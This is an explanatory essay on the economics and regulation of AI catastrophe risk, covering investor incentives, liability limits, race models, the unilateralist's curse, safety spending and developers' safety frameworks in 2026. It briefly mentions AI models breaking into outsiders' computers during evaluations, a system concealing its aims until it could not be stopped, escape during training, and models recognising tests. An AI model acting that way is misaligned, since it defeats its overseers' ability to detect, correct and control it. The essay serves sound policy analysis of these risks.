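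The economist Alex Tabarrok made a similar argument about nuclear war in FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017). The main index of American shares hardly moved during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Tabarrok thinks this was because investors had nothing better to buy, though some people conclude that they saw little danger. Someone who expects IBM to do badly can sell its shares and buy something else, but a nuclear war would probably destroy the bond market too. Spending everything beforehand would also be a poor plan, because it would give little extra pleasure and be ruinous if the war never came.

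In 2022 the investment strategist Peter Berezin put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10% and still advised clients to hold shares. The economist Willem Buiter, in a reply that Daily Maverick republished, agreed that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse but said investors should still take the risk into account. A share is worth its expected future dividends, so a 10% chance that there will be none should lower its price. In the example above, it lowers the expected value of the AI shares from $12,000 to $10,800. Both arguments can be right, because extinction risk does not affect the choice between two assets that it would destroy equally, but it makes both worth less compared with spending the money now.

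The risk also stops cancelling if it is concentrated in the same futures as the profits. Suppose the $16,000 result requires very powerful AI, and only very powerful AI could kill everyone. If it does so 40% of the time, the shares have an expected value of 0.5 × 0.6 × $16,000 + 0.5 × $8,000 = $8,800. The bonds are worth 0.8 × $11,000, which is also $8,800. Above 40%, even a completely selfish investor should prefer the bonds, because many of the futures in which the shares do best are futures in which nobody can collect. (Extinction risk lowers the premium on AI shares in Chen's model for a related reason.)

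Professional investors seem to ignore the risk of extinction. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports that an S&P analyst, when asked in September whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, said no. The article suggests that the danger helps AI sales, since companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. A few days later, AI shares fell around the world after the heads of several leading companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The cancelling argument would predict this, because a slowdown would cost shareholders money in a future where they are alive to feel the loss.

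### The cost to everyone else

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a leading AI developer, and this raises the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 expected deaths. US policy values a life at $10 million, so those deaths represent a cost of $8 billion, eight times the investment. The investor bears $1 of that cost, for their own added one-in-ten-million chance of dying.

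The assumption of one in ten million isn't extravagant. Five large technology firms have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on AI. If $3 trillion of AI spending raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each $1 billion would account for an average increase of about one in 300,000. Adding another $1 billion has a smaller effect, because other investors would have supplied much of the money anyway. If 97% of the added $1 billion only replaced money others would have invested, it would raise the chance of extinction by one in ten million.

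The value of a life matters just as much. Gans reports that the economist Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends on protection against asteroids. At that value, the 800 deaths would cost $600 million, less than the stake. The $10 million figure comes from a rich country, and most of the people at risk live in poorer ones, whose governments generally use lower values. But neither figure counts future generations, and including them would make the loss much larger.

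Investment also has external benefits. If innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, a project that earns $100 million more than an ordinary investment brings other people about $4.4 billion in benefits. This is less than the $8 billion in harm, but halving the assumed effect on extinction would make the investment roughly break even for society. The investor has no financial reason to find out whether the benefits to others exceed the harm.

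### Why damages cannot deter the worst losses

The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If AI killed everyone, no courts would remain to award damages. Even if they did, eight billion deaths at $10 million each would come to $80 quadrillion, about 53,000 times the $1.5 trillion that Anthropic was worth at its IPO price.

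Liability also fails for survivable disasters that cost more than the company is worth, because the company cannot pay the full damages. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". A safety measure that would remove a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster is worth $100 billion to society. Shareholders in a $1.5 trillion company can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so the measure is worth at most $15 billion to them, even if the disaster were ten times as large.

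The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed getting around this by charging companies for the risk of a disaster when they have a near miss. Suppose a type of failure has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage and a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The larger risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. A court could recover that by adding $100 billion in punitive damages each time the smaller accident happened, which a company like Anthropic could pay. This gives developers a reason to prevent the larger disaster.

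The method doesn't work for extinction unless the chance is extremely small. A 0.01% chance of an $80 quadrillion loss would require $800 trillion in damages for each near miss. Courts would also have to decide how much an accident raised the chance of a catastrophe, which experts can't agree on. And some catastrophes might happen without a near miss. For example, if a system concealed its aims until nobody could stop it, there would be no earlier harm to sue over.

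Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes that developers put up money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they launched a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. Enforcement would therefore not depend on a court surviving the disaster or on anyone proving what caused it. The main weakness is that nobody yet knows how to certify a superintelligence as safe.

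Compulsory insurance could make up for a small company's lack of money and give insurers a reason to inspect its work. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that this depends on liability. If companies don't expect to pay for the harm they cause, neither do their insurers, and premiums stop reflecting the risk. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that insurance would still improve the incentives of thinly funded developers, but it lists companies that cannot pay and shocks that hit many policyholders at once as gaps. An insurer has limited liability too, so it has little reason to charge for losses that would bankrupt it.

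### Bills before American lawmakers in 2026

Lawmakers disagree about whether to extend or limit liability. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model state law that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to someone else. Even under strict liability, though, victims might not be fully compensated if the company couldn't pay.

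Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill filed in February, would do nearly the opposite. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 people and $1 billion of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Clear rules might persuade more companies to publish their safety plans. But the bill would also protect developers who were careless but not reckless from lawsuits over the very accidents that are large enough to serve as warnings and small enough for them to pay for.

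*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders.

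Blocking a model is better suited than damages to losses on the scale of extinction, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. But someone has to see the danger in time. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A model that seemed harmless in tests might not meet that standard until it was too late. A rule that applies only at release would also miss a system that escaped during development, and no American law can bind a developer in China.

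### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Many people who fear superintelligence help to build it. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has explained his participation by saying that it would happen without him. The full argument needs four premises:

- Someone will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
- They would be less careful than we are.
- Our share in the work makes the industry or the technology safer.
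- Our entry does not speed up the race.

Suppose a rival's superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of extinction and ours 10%, and we have a 30% chance of getting there first. If we enter, the total risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, which is 3 percentage points lower than if we stay out. An investor who raised our chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, saving 80,000 lives in expectation. If these assumptions are right, a stake like the one that caused 800 expected deaths in the earlier example could do a lot of good.

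That saving disappears if there is less than an 85% chance that anyone builds superintelligence without us, because 0.85 × 20% is 17%. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Sebastian Raschka calculates that in December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public closed models. So a single company or investor can reasonably say that staying out would change little. The American government can't say this as easily, since its decision would stop several of the leading developers and could make a treaty with China possible. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which "it will happen anyway" is true partly because every participant believes it.

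The evidence that rivals are less careful is mixed. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and a company that cared only about sales might not have. But both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into outsiders' computers during evaluations. Tan observes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work by pointing to someone less trustworthy. They could all be right about some distant rival, but at most one of them can be running the safest company. If our system carried an 18% risk instead of 10%, entering would lower the total risk by only 0.6 percentage points.

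The best argument for participating is that it might influence rivals. If our presence led them to cut their risk from 20% to 15%, the total risk would fall to 13.5%. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger models to stricter safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about eight months. But the British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit.

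Anthropic has also long argued that a leading company gets to influence policy in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports on a draft bill that the company was circulating to lawmakers in October. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and says it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Three stronger proposals were before Congress by December, which makes it less convincing to defend the bill on the grounds that a weak law that passes is better than a strong one that fails. The argument about influence is weaker still for ordinary shareholders, who have little say in what Anthropic does.

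The history of AI companies is evidence against the claim that a new entrant does not speed up the race. Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023 to counter OpenAI and Google. Each group thought it would be safer than the companies already in the race, but became another competitor. In the example, entry does more harm than good if speeding up the race adds more than 3 points to everyone's risk. The best reply is that a careful leader could use its lead to work on safety, as the company in Gan's plan does. It would need to be more than a few months ahead and willing to use that time, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic not to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

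### A race in which shared ruin deters nobody

Tan's model explains how rivals can race towards a disaster that neither wants. Two countries can deploy advanced AI. The first to do so pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gets most of its value V. The other gets a share S. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a loss D. With a chance π that the system is safe, their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

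follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Each country prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher, which is the case when V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]. This condition does not depend on D because the loss (1 − π)D is the same in both lines and cancels, much as extinction did for the investor.

Suppose two countries are racing to deploy a system that has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the leader gains 10 and the follower gains nothing. If it isn't, each country loses 200. Leading also costs 1. The leader's expected payoff is 9 − 20 − 1 = −12, and the follower's is −20. Both countries race because leading is better than following, although each would get 0 if nobody deployed. A planner who counted both countries' losses would expect a total of −32. Tan calls the range of cases like this the "suicide region". A larger loss from ruin (D) widens the region, because it makes deployment worse for everyone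 without reducing either country's incentive to go first.

The replacement argument makes the race worse. If each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, going first seems to prevent a disaster. The benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is D multiplied by the difference in safety, so the people who fear catastrophe most would have the strongest reason to hurry. In the example, if the rival's system were only 80% safe, going first would be worth an extra 20, which is more than the whole prize.

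Tan proposes changing the payoffs by sharing the gains or requiring a deposit. In this example, neither country would deploy before a planner would if the loser of the race received about 49% of the gains. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be 2D, or 400, to match the planner's choice in every case, and he admits that nobody could post that much. That figure assumes a country forfeits the deposit only if its system proves unsafe. Elsewhere, he describes forfeiting it for an uncertified launch. If that forfeiture were certain, any deposit above 8 would be enough to stop deployment in this example, because the leader expects to gain only 8 by going first. The penalty therefore doesn't need to be as large as the catastrophe. Finding someone who could collect it from the United States or China is a harder problem than setting its size.

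### A race that self-interest can stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A superintelligence built by a racing state has a 15% chance of escaping control, while one built by a state that paused for safety has no chance of escaping. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a loss of control harms each state by an amount C.

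Suppose the states are equally capable. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. In one of the paper's settings, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%. Its expected payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C),

which is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, a state that pauses still wins 18% of the time, and the same calculation shows that it should pause when C is above about 8.9. The table applies the paper's formulas to three settings.

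| Setting | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but success is more uncertain | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

A state with a C of 8.9 would rather lose the race safely than win it with a 10% or greater chance of catastrophe. If C is above 8.9 for both states, both pause even if they don't trust each other. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. Each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and will race otherwise, so inspections and diplomacy can decide the result.

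A large lead can prevent an agreement. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause at a C of 2 even if the other races. The weaker state will race because it would almost certainly lose otherwise. A joint pause is stable only if the weaker state's C is above about 3.6.

The two models differ on whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan assumes the chance of ruin is the same whoever deploys, so a country gains no safety by letting its rival go first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses might still win, and its system would be safe. If racing and pausing states both carried a 15% risk, C would cancel out there too, and both would race however bad the catastrophe was. If the rival in Tan's example were certain to deploy only a safe system, the follower would expect 0 instead of −20, so the leader's −12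 would be a reason to wait.

Neither assumption is fully realistic. A pause is unlikely to reduce the risk to zero, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence, which would reduce the benefit of letting a careful state win. Tan treats the rival's launch as the default, which leaves out the possibility that both countries wait. Inspections could allow this by showing each country that the other is not about to deploy. Tan thinks they would calm the race early on but might set off a sprint near the end, when a country could see that it was about to lose.

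Events since the summer give each model some support. Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow a race unless they lead to new rules on liability or sharing the gains. After the July break-ins, some company leaders called for a slower pace and lawmakers drafted stronger bills, but planned spending kept rising. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious harm, which would make a moratorium more likely. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so that trend can reverse.

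### When the most optimistic actor decides

Even without a prize for going first, a dangerous launch becomes more likely as more actors are able to make one. Suppose ten developers could each launch a superintelligence that would in fact be a disaster. All ten want what is best for humanity, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the launch is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

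1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Whoever makes the most optimistic mistake decides for everyone, so nine careful developers can't make up for one who is wrong. To keep the total risk at 5%, each of the ten would need an error rate of about 0.5%.

The 40% total applies if the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the total would be closer to 5%. But a shared test would not help if it were badly flawed.

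Developers can reduce the danger by agreeing not to act alone. If a launch required two of the ten to judge it safe, the chance of a wrong launch would fall from 40% to about 9%. If it required six, the chance would be about one in 360,000. Requiring everyone's consent, however, could block a system that really was safe. If each developer had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one would block it would be 40%.

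Bidders for a company face a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose ten investors bid for an AI start-up that is worth $10 billion, and their estimates fall at random between $5 billion and $15 billion. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about $14.1 billion. If everyone bids their own estimate, the winner overpays by about $4.1 billion on average. An experienced bidder therefore asks what the company would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower, and bids less. A developer that is the only one willing to launch should likewise treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it has made a mistake.

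A bidder who ignores this advice mostly loses their own money, and a cautious bidder can avoid the winner's curse by letting someone else win. A cautious AI developer can't protect itself by staying out, because it would also suffer if a more optimistic rival launched and caused a catastrophe.

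## Paying to reduce the risk and investing in stages

A government or company that goes ahead with building superintelligence still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. It can also invest in stages, releasing money or permission only as the project passes tests. Safety spending can lower the chance of catastrophe only if the safety work is effective, and investing in stages can do so only if someone has the power to stop the project.

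### How much safety to buy

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks what share of their income, s, they should spend on reducing the risk of extinction. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L.

The left side is safety spending divided by consumption. On the right side, η is the effectiveness of spending, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. δ is the risk, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, L is about 180. The formula leaves out future generations.

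With inputs that Jones considers low, the right side is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP. In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same figure with spending that is ten times as effective against a risk a tenth as large.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nothing shows 4% was the right amount. Staying at home also protected people directly, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

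In Jones's full model, spending becomes less effective as people spend more. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
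| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount also falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

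However, the March 2025 draft's baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP is too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending that much for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years of income, or more than $130,000. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model's risk reduction is based on ten years of spending, but its cost includes only one year of lost consumption.

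If the cost includes all ten years, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and 15.8% of GDP becomes the best spending for a risk of 10%. For a 5% risk, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best spending is 8.3%. Jones's main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, then requires a risk of about 2.6% if his other baseline assumptions hold. The 1.8% from the simple formula likewise falls to about 0.18% a year if the spending has to last a decade.

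### How much the money achieves

The weakest input is the estimate of how much risk spending would remove. Nobody has ever spent a year's GDP on AI safety, so there is no evidence of what it would achieve. With a 5% risk and the full cost counted, the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP if a year's GDP would remove 50% of the avoidable risk, but zero if it would remove less than about 28%.

The answer changes so abruptly partly because the model assumes that the thousandth billion dollars does almost as much good as the first. In practice, funders can start with the most promising research, so a government can ask the easier question of whether another $1 billion is worthwhile. If each life is valued at $10 million, $1 billion equals the value of 100 lives. If we count only the 340 million people in the United States, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more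 than one in 3.4 million. If the risk is 1%, that is a reduction of about 1/34,000 of the risk.

That is a low bar, but safety research could fail to meet it. Some of it could increase the danger, since methods that make a model more reliable can also make it more useful and speed up the race. Jones lists the evidence on how well safety research works among his open questions.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) extends the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, in which a company developing AI at full speed runs a 75% risk of catastrophe over 18 months. The company uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. If customers gave up about two months' worth of services over that period, and the company put the freed computing power into safety research, much of it early, the chance of catastrophe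 would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with a lower estimate. Early research helps most because it makes every later system safer. As before, the model's inputs are judgements rather than measurements.

Gan also asks whether the computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers loses less if they can use everything that capability research frees when it ends, because slowing that research would make them wait longer. Taking it from capability research loses less if that research uses more than about 64% of the total. One leading developer's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs are for something other than serving paying customers, which suggests that slowing capability research might be the better way to provide for safety.

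### What people actually spend

DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, puts worldwide spending on reducing AI's existential risk at a little over $100 million in the previous year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main charitable funders, whose figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. The totals include some double counting and several guesses, and the two sources may not count the same work as safety. Even so, spending has grown many times over since 2017, when one estimate quoted in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put it at about $9 million.

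The charitable total for 2026 is still small compared with what Jones recommends. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, which is over 170 times the charitable total. Even 0.18% of GDP would be about $56 billion. The five large technology firms' capital spending for 2026 is about $755 billion, more than 400 times the charitable total.

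The comparison leaves out spending by developers and governments, and developers may well spend more than charities. If Anthropic used 5% of its computing power for safety, as Gan assumes in the starting case, that would be about $3.5 billion of the $70.7 billion due in the year after September. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the research team less than a year later.

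Much of the money for outside scrutiny comes from AI fortunes (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though only part of that would go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the July break-in for OpenAI. A serious accident could lower the value of AI shares and so shrink the budgets of the people best placed to investigate it.

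Jones suggests asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. A 1% levy on the five firms' capital spending would raise about $7.5 billion a year, four times the charitable total. A levy on chips alone would raise less, but it would not depend on donors' goodwill.

### Releasing money in stages

In staged investment, a project gets more money or permission only after it passes a stated test. Venture capitalists fund start-ups this way, and drug regulators usually allow a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well.

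Suppose an AI project costs $100 billion and has a 30% chance of earning $300 billion, and otherwise earns nothing. Funding it all at once has an expected value of 0.3 × 300 − 100 = −$10 billion. If a $10 billion trial would show whether the project will succeed, an investor can pay the other $90 billion only when the result is good. The expected value becomes

0.3 × (300 − 90) − 10 = $53 billion,

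and the most the investor can lose on a failure is $10 billion.

A series of payments gives an investor a real option only if the investor has a credible right to make the later choice, can lose only a limited amount before then, and still has a real decision to make, according to earlier research cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026). Tewari, a venture investor, models companies adopting AI. In the model, a trial is better than waiting only if the company learns enough from it to justify its cost.

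For superintelligence, the hardest condition to meet is keeping the loss limited, because a system could escape during training or testing. The important decisions would therefore be whether to train the system and whether to let employees use it.

Fixed contracts weaken the power to stop. Suppose the investor in the example has already promised to pay 80% of the second stage, or $72 billion, whatever the trial shows. The expected value drops from $53 billion to

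0.3 × (300 − 90) − 0.7 × 72 − 10 = $2.6 billion.

The contract also changes the decision after the trial. Suppose the result is ambiguous and leaves a 10% chance of success, with an expected value of $30 billion. Without the contract, the investor would stop, because continuing costs $90 billion. With it, continuing costs only $18 billion more than stopping, so the investor would continue.

Anthropic is in a similar position. About 80% of the computing spending it planned in September either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not it used the computing, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, were more flexible because it could cancel most of them with 90 days' notice.

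These contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for the machines but not to train stronger AI on them. Gan quotes the company describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research and customers. So it could stop training a dangerous model and use the machines to sell existing ones or to do safety research. But Anthropic also warns that some of its infrastructure may be poorly suited to other uses, and customers might leave for a rival with a better model.

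Debt adds to the pressure because a company still owes interest during a pause. A company that had borrowed $50 billion at 8% would owe $4 billion in interest for each year it waited. Money already spent should not affect the decision, but managers may find it hard to ignore if they would have to admit a costly mistake.

Investors who fund a private company in several rounds can refuse to join the next round. The buyers in Anthropic's IPO gave up that power, because the company received about $79 billion at once and none of it depended on passing a safety test. A government can still legally refuse permission, but doing so becomes harder as more jobs and pensions come to depend on AI.

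### How much risk regulators tolerate

A staged plan needs a rule for when a project may continue. One possibility is a risk threshold, a maximum acceptable probability of harm.

American and European aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this from the safety record, which showed about one serious accident every million hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a target of one in 10 million per hour for all such faults and divided it among about 100 possible failures.

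The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risk to people living near a nuclear power station. The possibility of a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of accidental death. For individual plants, the commission uses a benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe damage to the reactor's core.

Figures for AI are much further apart. In Jones's earlier model, faster growth is worth a risk of extinction of up to 4.9% when γ is 2, while the limit in Growiec and Prettner's main case is 0.28%. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, has urged AI companies to similarly calculate the chance of losing control. The AI Futures Project proposes a monthly limit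 on risk, according to Gan. A limit of 0.1%, for example, would allow a total risk of about 1.8% over 18 months.

Even an agreed threshold would be hard to check. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 uses without a failure. Testing for one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid such long tests by combining parts whose failure rates they can measure. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

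A developer of superintelligence has no such record and can't assume that its safeguards would fail independently. The system might also behave differently outside testing. Barrett and colleagues find that moving from everyday to aviation-level reliability takes "a massive increase in rigour and evidence". They also warn that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands the argument. A regulator that accepted a calculated risk of one in a million would mostly be trusting the people who calculated it.

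Developers therefore rely mainly on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Crossing a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. Testers can check a capability more easily than a probability of catastrophe, but a model below the threshold is safe only if the threshold is set correctly.

### The developers' own rules in late 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is "a voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic overhauled the policy and dropped its promise not to train stronger models unless adequate safeguards were ready. It now publishes safety goals and periodic risk reports instead. Three more versions took effect between late April and early July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop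 biological and chemical weapons. Companies have good reasons to correct a badly designed test, but a threshold they can change within months constrains them only weakly.

The August report argues that severe hidden misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, but acknowledges that these models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. An investor can't easily compare "very unlikely" with a limit of 5% or 0.1%.

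Some of Anthropic's safety goals are easier to check. In February it gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, using an automated system. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and success against known kinds of attack may not protect against a much more capable AI.

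OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. Its April 2025 version requires safeguards before release if a model has "high" capability in a dangerous area, and during development if the capability is "critical". It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one careless company could lower the standard for others.

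According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic postponed the release of its newest model by six weeks in November 2026 and limited employees' use of it because its systems for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. Amodei said the delay could be extended in January. The company will also try waiting two weeks before using a new model to help train later ones.

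This is better evidence than a written promise, because a delay costs money and may help competitors. The delay partly contradicts Mowshowitz's conclusion from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But Anthropic delayed a finished model and kept training stronger ones. It also decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so large. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. CyberScoop reports that he would prefer pauses in training to a cap on computing power for research, because a pause that ends when safeguards are ready gives companies a reason to develop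 them. He suggests a federal AI centre could decide when a pause is needed.

Outside evaluators have gained much better access. Anthropic now gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. In its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, the company said it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors that let it remove confidential information and request delays in publication. Evaluators who can see a company's internal work are more likely to find problems than those who test only a finished model. They can warn the public, but these arrangements do not let them stop a training run.

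Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint safety standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Shared standards could make it harder for one company to gain an advantage by skimping on safety. But the companies plan to set it up without government oversight, so it would have no legal power over a member that failed its tests or a rival that refused to join.
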